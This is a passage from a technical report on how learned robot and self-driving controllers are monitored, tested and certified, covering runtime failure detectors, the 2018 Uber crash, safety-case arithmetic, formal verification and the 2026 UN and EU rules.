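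To test this, Gilpin took 18,538 labelled objects from a public collection of driving recordings and corrupted about half of them. Some pedestrians became traffic cones, for example, and some objects changed size. When the system reported every warning, it correctly classified 85.6% of the objects as intact or corrupted. Always favouring one component raised this to 88.9%, and the safety priority raised it to 93.5%. Compared with reporting every warning, the safety priority cut missed errors from 7.3% to 1.7% of all objects and false alarms from 7.1% to 4.8%. Since only about half the objects were intact, the system still raised a false alarm for roughly one intact object in ten. The errors were also artificial, and a real network's mistakes may be harder to detect.

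The definition of a threat would need to change for other robots. Someone reading in an armchair is not moving, so the definition would exclude them even when a robot carries hot coffee past. The ranking also has no separate place for people outside the vehicle. Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* raises another difficulty, which is that several courses of action may each have a convincing explanation. It suggests simulating the consequences of each one before choosing.

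### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator inside to supervise it. Gilpin recreated the crash in a driving simulator with three components: vision, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and "tactics" (braking and steering).

In the simulation, the vision component's label for the woman kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The vision monitor flagged this as unreasonable, since one object cannot be all three. The lidar monitor reported a large moving object, and the tactics monitor reported that the car was travelling fast and straight. The synthesizer discounted vision, relied on lidar and output this conclusion: "The best option is to veer and slow down."

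The report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the components differently. The table shows how the car's software labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
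| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The inconsistent labels came from lidar, the component that Gilpin's system treated as reliable. Gilpin had worked from the preliminary report, which did not identify the sensor responsible, and had entered the changing vision labels by hand. The reconstruction therefore shows that the method can resolve this kind of conflict, but not that it would have resolved the real one.

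More seriously, the NTSB found that each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. A woman walking steadily across the road therefore appeared as a series of new objects, most of them standing still. Gilpin's rule counts only moving objects as threats, so a monitor that relied on the car's own tracking could have missed her too. The monitor would have had to work out her movement from the raw lidar measurements, as Gilpin's program did in the simulation.

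Still, a much simpler monitor that flagged changing labels could have slowed the car 4.2 seconds before impact. By then the label had already changed from vehicle to unknown object and back, and the car did not recognise an emergency for another three seconds. Whether such a monitor would be practical depends on how often labels change harmlessly, and the report does not include that figure.

### Warning signs in current robot models

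A vision-language-action model outputs joint movements, and ConceptNet has no information about whether an elbow should turn by two degrees. Monitors for these models instead calculate a failure score, a number that rises as failure seems more likely.

Some monitors measure uncertainty. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method that combines two signs of it. The first is that the camera images differ from those in successful runs. The second is that the movements are widely scattered when the controller generates many possible ones for the same moment. FIPER measures this scatter with entropy rather than variance, because a controller that may pass an obstacle on either side has a high variance even when both paths are good. Entropy stays low if the movements fall into a few tight groups.

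FIPER raises an alarm only if the robot's images are unfamiliar and it lacks a clear plan, and both signs persist over a short period. For example, a new tablecloth makes the images unfamiliar, but it doesn't trigger an alarm if the robot still has a clear plan. The method needs no examples of failure, which is useful when failures cause damage.

Other monitors measure whether successive plans agree. In the tests in *FailureSpot* (2026), π0 planned 50 actions at a time and carried out five before planning again. Each new plan therefore overlapped with 45 actions of the old one. If the old plan moves the hand left at some moment and the new plan moves it right, the controller may be failing. This check doesn't work for OpenVLA, which plans only one action at a time.

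A third approach uses the activations inside the robot's network. *SAFE* (2025) found that these activations look similar in failing runs even when the tasks differ, and trained a small network to recognise the pattern. On new tasks, the better version gave a random failed run a higher failure score than a random successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method based on successive plans reached about 74%.

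That figure doesn't show whether the warning comes early enough. In one example from *SAFE*, the activations entered the failure pattern when the robot dropped a pot, too late to prevent the drop. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained its monitor, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the mistake. It counted a detection only if the warning came no later than the mistake. An AI model estimated the time of each mistake from video.

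On simulated skills missing from its training, VLA-TuG caught 39% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from zero to 40%, while a *SAFE*-type monitor caught 30%. On new tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG caught 26% and the *SAFE*-type monitor caught 25%.

### Choosing the threshold

A failure score is useful only with a threshold for raising the alarm, and conformal calibration is one way to set that threshold from recorded runs. Suppose an engineer records 19 successful runs of the coffee robot and notes the highest failure score in each. If the engineer accepts a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, the threshold is the 18th lowest of the 19 scores, say 0.62.

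If a new successful run is like the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2/20, or 10%, chance of happening. In general, with n recorded runs and an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the recorded score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The calculation makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *SAFE* and FIPER extend this method by varying the threshold during the run, since a score may rise at a difficult moment such as a grasp even in a successful run.

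The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that almost never detects a failure can satisfy it. It holds on average over many possible sets of recorded runs, so any one set of 19 may give a false-alarm rate above 10%. Most importantly, the new runs must resemble the recorded ones. If someone moves the coffee robot to a darker room, every score may rise and the 10% guarantee no longer holds.

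Podolinsky and colleagues found that thresholds based on the highest score in each run kept false alarms within the chosen limit in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new tasks. Their method sets limits on both false alarms and missed failures, and gives no threshold if it cannot support both limits. It gave none in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, depending on the limits. When it did give one, the false-alarm limit held in every experiment on familiar tasks but in only 40% to 86% on new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) explores training and calibrating the monitor on deliberately altered scenes as another remedy.

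### Different controllers fail in different ways

The best warning sign also depends on how the controller generates movements. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on three controllers in simulation, using SafeContract, a monitor that reads only the commands sent to the motors. VQ-BeT chooses from a fixed set of movement codes, Diffusion Policy gradually turns random noise into a smooth path, and ACT generates continuous movements in chunks. The first two pushed an object into position, and ACT passed a cube between two arms.

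The table shows how often each sign was stronger in a random failed run than in a random successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Warning sign | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements that reverse direction | 93% | 79% | 91% |
| Jerky motion | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| Breaking the speed limit | 69% | 41% | 52% |
| Standing still | 49% | 50% | 53% |

VQ-BeT's failures were jerky because it jumps from one movement code to another. Diffusion Policy smooths out such jumps, so jerkiness is no guide to its failures. Gupta concludes that engineers have to match the monitor to the controller, and that speed checks, which are the most common safeguard, say almost nothing about whether the task will fail. (A speed limit is still worth having, because a slower arm does less damage when it hits someone.)

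The case for matching signs to controllers is weaker than Gupta suggests, since reversals worked well for all three controllers. ACT also had a different task from the other two, which may explain some of the differences. Gupta calculated each sign over a whole run, so the results don't show that an alarm would have come in time to prevent the failure.

All these monitors would miss the coffee robot that carries a mug ten centimetres from a reader's ear, because it moves smoothly, its plan is clear and it completes the task. To catch this, a monitor needs a rule about the behaviour itself. For example, it could calculate a rulebook's violation score for coming within a metre of a person while the robot moves.

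### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of its runs, and its monitor detects 90% of the failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of the successful runs. In 1,000 runs there are 20 failures, and the monitor catches 18. It also raises 49 false alarms in the 980 successful runs. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, or about 27%. As a formula, the share of real alarms is

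pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than detecting more failures. Catching all 20 failures would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 29%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. Gilpin and Kagal's monitor would do badly in practice by the same formula. It caught 42 of 50 unreasonable descriptions but also rejected ten of 50 reasonable ones. If only 2% of descriptions were unreasonable, about 8% of its alarms would be real.

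Podolinsky and colleagues could guarantee that at least 58% to 71% of alarms on familiar tasks were real, depending on the limits they chose. But this share depends on how often the robot fails in the tests, so it would be lower for a more reliable robot with the same monitor.

Uber feared that false alarms would make its car manoeuvre violently and unnecessarily, so it added a delay to the car's emergency response. NTSB investigators found that when the software detected an emergency, it held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. At 43 miles per hour, the car covered about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown, although braking hard would have reduced the force of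 the impact. Uber later changed this.

### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, but that can be dangerous. If the alarm sounds when the coffee is ten centimetres from the reader's ear, stopping leaves the mug there, and hard braking may spill it. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall on someone. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the robot should do in each kind of situation.

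Slowing down is often enough to keep a robot safe. The warehouse robot in Or's example needs 0.95 metres to stop but can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor. If the monitor lowers the commanded speed from 1.2 to 1 metre per second, the stopping distance falls to 0.76 metres and the robot can keep moving. A safety filter does this automatically by replacing an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, but it can only enforce limits that engineers have written as formulas.

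Another option is to hand control to a simpler program that engineers can verify thoroughly, such as one that only lowers an arm to the table. The Uber car had a simple safeguard of this kind in Volvo's emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. A fallback therefore needs its own reliable connection to the brakes or motors, and it has to take over early enough to prevent harm.

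The response can also depend on the kind of failure. VLA-TuG lists the three most likely kinds, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using the most dangerous of them to decide whether the robot should stop, try again or hand over to a person. In one simulated run, the robot was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a dish rack. After the alarm, a program paused the controller, moved the gripper towards the correct compartment and let the controller finish. The researchers present this as a demonstration and do not report how often such corrections work.

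Asking a person for help works only if the person has time to respond. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB's summary of the Uber case, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone. But the car did not alert the operator when it first detected the emergency. It did so only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive driver to respond.

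## What evidence can certify a learned controller?

Tests, rulebooks, failure searches and runtime monitors supply evidence for an assessor deciding whether to approve a robot, but each covers only part of the robot's behaviour. Assessors can combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In June 2026, a United Nations forum made the safety case the basis for approving self-driving vehicles, but the rules for other robots are older or unfinished.

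### Why assessors cannot just trace the code

Engineers certify conventional software for aircraft and cars by tracing it, under standards such as DO-178C and ISO 26262. They write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code. Suppose the coffee robot had a hand-written controller, with a requirement that limits its speed near people. The matching line might be

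if mug_full and person_distance < 2 then speed = min(speed, 0.5).

An assessor can check that a line of code meets its requirement, that the tests try each condition as both true and false, and that the program contains no code without a requirement.

An assessor can trace almost nothing in a trained network. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a single run executes nearly every line, so a test can cover all the code but hardly any of the behaviour. The behaviour depends on the network's parameters, none of which corresponds to an action such as slowing down near people. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railways, says that data determine what a learned component does, rather than the instructions that govern conventional software.

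They also list three reasons why a trained network can differ from the function its designers wanted. The network may be too simple to represent that function. The training examples may be a poor sample, for instance if nobody in them sat in an armchair. Or training may not find the best parameters for those examples. An assessor could miss all three problems even after reading every line of code.

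Some requirements are also hard to specify. An engineer can state a speed limit exactly, but not what a person looks like to a camera from every angle and in every light. Delseny and colleagues count this among seven main challenges for certification, along with data quality, robustness and explainability. They considered only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, which excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

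### A safety case for the coffee robot

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence for those claims, and arguments for why the evidence is enough. Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until they can test each one. The following invented fragment deals with one hazard, a hot drink passing close to someone in a chair.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | In lit rooms with level floors, the robot brings a hot drink within a metre of a seated person in at most one delivery in 100,000. |
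| Argument | This happens only if the controller steers too close and the runtime monitor then fails to stop the robot in time. |
| Claim A | The controller steers too close in at most one delivery in 500. |
| Evidence for A | Test deliveries in a random sample of suitable rooms |
| Claim B | When the controller steers too close, the monitor fails at most once in 200 times. |
| Evidence for B | Staged approaches to a dummy in a chair |
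| Assumption | The staged approaches resemble those the controller would make by itself. |

The arithmetic is correct, since 1/500 × 1/200 is 1/100,000, but the assumption that the monitor fails independently of the controller is weak. A monitor that uses the controller's camera shares its blind spots. If the monitor fails in half of the close approaches, the rate is 1/500 × 1/2, or one in 1,000, which is a hundred times the claimed rate. The staged tests would not reveal this if the dummy was always in plain view. A monitor that uses a laser scanner would make the argument much stronger.

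A full safety case would have further branches for spills, falls and blocked exits. It would also have to show that the monitor's emergency stop doesn't spill coffee on the person it protects.

The manufacturer normally writes the safety case and has an interest in its conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe. An assessor should therefore look for reasons the argument might fail, called defeaters, and not just check that every claim has a supporting document.

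### Safety cases for vehicles that take instructions

A passenger can tell a vision-language-action (VLA) model to do something dangerous, a hazard that older safety cases did not cover. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAISE for this problem. RAISE starts from hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard procedure in the car industry. Engineers list the vehicle's functions and the situations it will meet, work out what happens if a function fails in each situation, and rate the result by how severe, likely and controllable it is.

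The standard procedure considers only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues add "safe events", in which the passenger gives a harmless instruction and the vehicle should carry it out. They then provide two reusable templates, or patterns:

- The Reject Instruction pattern argues that the vehicle refuses dangerous instructions. It splits the claim by situation, such as an instruction given at a junction that could cause a crash.
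- The Accept Adequate Instructions pattern argues in the same way that the vehicle follows safe ones.

The two patterns matter together because either goal is easy to reach alone. A vehicle can reject every dangerous instruction by ignoring its passenger, and it can accept almost every safe one by approving nearly everything, as RoboBrain did in the EmbodiSafety benchmark.

Yu and colleagues applied RAISE to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator and uses only a camera. They listed five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, changing lanes and reversing. Their top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and they limit this claim to the simulator, where other road users behave randomly.

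The case study shows how to organise the argument, but it doesn't show that SimLingo is safe. It gives no error rates for accepting dangerous instructions or rejecting safe ones, and an assessor would need both. The nine situations also describe what the car is doing, while the danger often depends on what is around it. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but may be lethal when a child is behind the car. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction's safety depends heavily on context, and they leave ambiguous and malicious instructions, uncertainty and explainability to future work.

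The same two patterns would suit a household robot. If someone tells it to "hurry up with the coffee", it can reasonably speed up in an empty corridor, but it should not do so beside an armchair.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Many branches of a safety case end in a failure rate, which engineers estimate from tests. If a controller fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is

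(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a controller fails at most once in 100,000 runs therefore takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. If each delivery takes a minute, including the time to refill the mug and reset the room, one coffee robot would need 208 days of continuous testing. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test plan that allows for one failure needs about 474,000 runs. Engineers have to choose the plan beforehand, because someone who keeps adding runs until the results look good will eventually pass some controllers that should fail.

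A robot's true failure rate has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly the claimed one in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about one in 2.8 million.

Rare and serious harm takes even more driving to measure. A fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death, roughly four times the distance in Waymo's report, to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well as the American average of one road death per 74 million miles.

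Splitting the claim can greatly reduce testing. In the coffee robot's safety case, claim A needs 1,500 clean deliveries and claim B needs 600 successful stops, for a total of 2,100 tests instead of 300,000. The confidence that both claims hold is then at least 90%, not 95%. The smaller number of tests is justified only if the staged approaches are realistic, so an assessor should spend more time on that assumption than on the 2,100 results.

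The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Suppose engineers make 300 deliveries in each of 1,000 homes without a failure. If failures depend mainly on the home, for example on whether it has a glass table, repeated deliveries in the same home add little evidence. The 300,000 runs then count as roughly 1,000 independent tests, one per home. They support a claim that at most 0.3% of homes cause failures, but the robot might fail every day in those homes.

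Simulation can supply 300,000 runs overnight, but the bound then applies to the failure rate in the simulator. The engineers need separate evidence that the real robot fails no more often than the simulated one.

### After an update or a move to new surroundings

These statistics apply only to the version of the controller that was tested. Strictly speaking, the count of clean runs goes back to zero when a developer retrains the network, because even a small change in the parameters can alter the controller's behaviour in any situation.

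Engineers can try to carry evidence over by comparing the two versions on recordings. If the new version would have given the same commands throughout a recorded delivery, that delivery would have gone the same way. Suppose the old controller fails in at most one delivery in 100,000, and the new one behaves differently in a share d of deliveries. The new failure rate is then at most

1/100,000 + d.

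To show that d is below one in 100,000, the engineers again need about 300,000 recordings, with no difference in any of them. That is still much less work than making new deliveries, since a computer can process recordings without running the robot. But a retrained network rarely gives exactly the same commands, so the engineers also have to show that the small differences are harmless. And if the update was meant to change the robot's behaviour, the comparison will fail because of that change.

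After an update to the controller, the list of hazards usually still applies, and so do tests of brakes and other parts that have not changed. The evidence for the monitor may no longer hold, even if the monitor is unchanged. Claim B concerns the close approaches that the controller makes, and a new controller may approach people from directions in which the monitor performs worse.

A change in operating conditions weakens the evidence even if the software stays the same. Suppose 3,000 of the 300,000 clean deliveries took place in dim rooms. The overall bound is one in 100,000, but for dim rooms alone it is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. A customer who keeps the curtains closed all day would get a guarantee a hundred times weaker. Tests that included no staircases provide no direct evidence about stairs.

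### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification can cover infinitely many cases at once. Engineers state a property precisely and prove that it holds for every input in a defined set. For a small network, they can do this by calculating the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose that one part of a controller sets the robot's speed from the measured distance d to a person:

speed = 0.2 + 0.5 × max(0, d − 0.4).

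If the measured distance d is between 0 and 1 metre, then max(0, d − 0.4) is between 0 and 0.6, so the commanded speed is between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second. This proves that the commanded speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second at those distances, which no number of test runs could establish with certainty.

The method becomes less precise in larger networks. Suppose two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a calculation that tracks only ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful. Exact methods avoid this, but the computation they need can grow exponentially with the number of units. Researchers have used them on networks of a few hundred units, such as ones for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which are far smaller than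 a robot model with billions of parameters.

For controllers that use cameras, the harder problem is specifying what to prove. Engineers can check that a gripper stays closed when the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 2%. That would not help with the robot that drops cups near a sunny window, because glare changes many pixels by far more than 2%. Engineers want to prove that the gripper stays closed for every image with a cup above the floor, but nobody has a formula for that set of images.

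Proving a property of a simple program between the network and the motors is often more practical than verifying the network itself. For Or's warehouse robot, which can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the formula for stopping distance gives a highest safe speed of about 1.04 metres per second. Engineers can prove that a speed limiter never lets a higher command through, whatever the network outputs, so the proof remains valid when the developer retrains the network.

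But the conclusion that the robot will stop in time also depends on the physical figures. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs about 94 centimetres to stop and will hit an obstacle it first sees at 80 centimetres, even though the theorem about the limiter is still true. An assessor therefore has to test every assumption in a proof on the real machine, and these tests have the same statistical limits as any others. A proof of this kind also covers only safety, so a robot that obeys its speed limit can still block a doorway for ten minutes.

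### The new rules for self-driving vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The companion global technical regulation has almost the same technical content but belongs to an agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose whether to put into its own law.

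Both apply to vehicles that can do all the driving within defined operating conditions, even if a person has to take over elsewhere. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a standard close to the one in the British draft principles. The evidence has several parts:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, which auditors examine
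- a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- monitoring after approval, with reports to the authorities on significant safety events
- equipment in the vehicle that records safety-relevant data

Manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. This requirement is useful because some learned simulators predict real failures badly.

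Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules do not set a single pass mark. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they have applied the standard of the competent and careful driver, without favoring any one approach. One company might compare crash rates, while another might compare reaction times with a model of a good driver. This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but it could lead two assessors to different conclusions about the same vehicle.

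A lenient assessor in one country could affect roads in many others. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which collects reports from the negotiations, records that Switzerland asked whether a provision on the powers of approval authorities also covered authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that it covered only the authority that grants the approval. Monitoring after approval should still reveal some of the assessor's mistakes.

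An official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force earlier, about a month after the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance.

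The global technical regulation has no direct force in the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, and must give notice with reasons if it decides it cannot. China is preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed both UN instruments in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

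### The rules for robot arms, mobile robots and humanoids

No equivalent international approval exists for robots that work off the road. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO, the international standards body, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers its installation and use, including work alongside people. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, so it has no application date of its own. The standard relies heavily on safety functions, such as an emergency stop or limits on speed and the force of contact with a person. An assessor can test these functions regardless of which program chooses the robot's movements.

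This works for a robot arm that can safely stop, but the usual emergency stop can make a humanoid fall over. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. Until it is finished, assessors have no dedicated international standard that defines a safe stop for a humanoid.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which is binding, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning.

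Whether a learned component falls in this category depends on what it does. If a coffee robot uses a trained network to detect people and trigger the emergency stop, the network performs a safety function and is in the category. If the network only steers, and a conventional laser scanner triggers the stop, the manufacturer has a good argument that the network falls outside it. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions, which also makes the safety case easier to write.

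The term "self-evolving" is a second source of doubt. Most robot networks stop learning before sale, so on a narrow reading they do not evolve. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation contains no explicit technical definition of the term, and that it is interpreted much more broadly than many technologists might assume.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for machines with high-risk AI. In July 2026, an amending regulation moved most of these into machinery law. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with risks at work, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but the effect will depend on what the Commission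 writes.

Human oversight is among the requirements to be carried over. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. Other provisions cover automatic record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

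Some duties will apply earlier to robots that drive themselves. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, describes a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines. The machine sends information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. Requiring these controls by law does not ensure that a supervisor would use them in time.

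The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status or date of application |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of self-driving vehicles | In force from about 30 January 2027, unless over a fifth of countries object |
| Global technical regulation | The same vehicles, as a template for national law | Adopted on 24 June 2026, no direct legal force |
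| UN guidance on both | How to interpret the requirements | Draft, possible adoption in March 2027 |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025, voluntary |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Draft |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including most robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| New AI requirements in that regulation | High-risk AI in machines | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
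| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Uses such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, other high-risk products | Products that remain directly under the Act | 2 August 2028 |

### What explanations add for an assessor

Explanations could help an assessor to trace a decision, reconstruct an accident and check a repair.

A decision is traceable if the assessor can link it to what the robot sensed, the software version, and the rule or calculation that determined it. This is easy when the decision comes from a rulebook. A vision-language-action model may instead produce a sentence of reasoning, but such sentences often have little influence on the robot's movement, so an assessor should treat them as claims that need evidence.

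After an accident, records are more useful than fluent explanations. Investigators of the 2018 Uber crash could work out the software's mistake partly from its record of labels and predicted paths. A network that turns images directly into movements has no such labels to store. The best substitute is a recording that lets investigators repeat the calculation exactly. It must include the camera images, the instruction, the commands, the network version and, if the controller chooses among movements at random, the random numbers it used. Investigators can then change one input at a time and see whether the robot would have made the same movement.

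UN Regulation No. 185 requires vehicles to record data. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the records to support accident investigations and to be particularly relevant to insurers and enforcement authorities. Whether investigators can repeat a network's calculation from these records depends on what each vehicle stores.

Explanations can also make the evidence for a repair much stronger. Suppose the retrained cup robot carries 40 cups past the sunny window without dropping any. By the exact version of the formula, its failure rate there is probably below about 7%. An assessor who knows that bright light caused the failures can also ask for the test with the lamp. The explanation helps the assessor choose which runs to ask for, though it doesn't reduce the number needed for a given bound.

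### Scores for auditability and levels of trust

A buyer or regulator might want a single score for how auditable a robot is, such as the share of decisions for which the records contain the inputs, the software version and a reason. This score would be useful for checking how complete the records are, but it would not measure how well the robot behaves. The coffee robot that passes ten centimetres from a reader's ear could score 100% if every close pass were fully recorded. A robot whose stated reasons are all false could also score 100%.

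Averaging several such measures can also hide a failure in one of them. A robot that scores 1 for its logs, 1 for repeatable calculations, 1 for readable explanations and 0 for faithful ones would average 0.75, which looks respectable, but its explanations would mislead an assessor who relied on them. Requiring a minimum score for each measure would be safer.

A better test would measure whether auditors can use the records. Engineers could plant 50 known faults in a controller and ask auditors who don't know the answers to identify each cause from the records. If the auditors identify 45, the score is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The HEXAR experiment came close to this. As in that experiment, planted faults may be easier to diagnose than natural ones, so the score would probably be too high.

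Machine builders already grade safety functions by performance level, from "a" to "e", under the standard ISO 13849-1. Level d, which is common for safety functions on industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers show that a system meets this limit by calculating from the failure rates of its components and its duplicate circuits. They cannot calculate a neural network's mistakes that way. Showing that a network meets level d by testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years for one robot.

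An alternative is to reduce a robot's supervision as evidence accumulates. The coffee robot might start with a person beside it, move to occasional checks after 3,000 deliveries without a failure, and work alone after 300,000. Each delivery counts towards the next level. But any delivery in which the supervisor stepped in to prevent a close pass must count as a failure, or the results will reflect the combined performance of the robot and its supervisor. People are also at risk while the evidence accumulates. A robot that fails once in 1,000 deliveries would have a 5% chance of passing the first stage, and if it passed, it would fail about 30 times in the next 30,000 deliveries.

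A level also has to fall when the evidence behind it no longer applies. A "level 3" label on the robot's casing would be misleading after a major update or a move to a darker building. The level applies only to a particular version, task and set of conditions, so a certificate should name all three.

### Should approval depend on an explanation?

Supporters of an explainability requirement, such as those who responded to the British call for evidence, appeal to public trust. An assessor has a more specific reason to want explanations, which is that they can help predict how the robot will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. If the coffee robot kept a metre away from the reader in every trial only because it tended to keep left, the trials would look perfect, but the robot might still hit the next reader who sits on the other side.

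Opponents reply that society accepts measured performance in other fields. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. Driving examiners judge candidates by how they drive. A strict requirement could also keep a safer but opaque controller off the market, or encourage developers to produce plausible explanations unrelated to its behaviour.

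Certifying a learned controller is less like licensing a driver than it seems. An examiner can pass a person after a short test because people have broadly similar eyes, reflexes and fears, and a candidate who stops for one child will also stop for a child in a different coat. An assessor cannot assume this about a network. Drug approval is a better comparison, but drug trials test a fixed substance, and regulators would not let a manufacturer change the molecule every month and rely on the old results.

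The value of an explanation depends on how the robot is used. For an arm that sorts parcels behind a fence, failures do little harm and conditions hardly change, so a few thousand test runs may be all the evidence an assessor needs. For a robot that moves among strangers in their homes, tests cannot cover every room, and knowing what causes its behavior would help a great deal. But current explanations of large networks are seldom reliable enough for this purpose. Requiring them for approval today would mostly reward explanations for being well written. It makes more sense to require records that let investigators reproduce a decision, tests that vary the suspected causes, and a simple, verified limit on the harm the robot can do when the network is wrong.

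## Can a human operator supervise the robot effectively?

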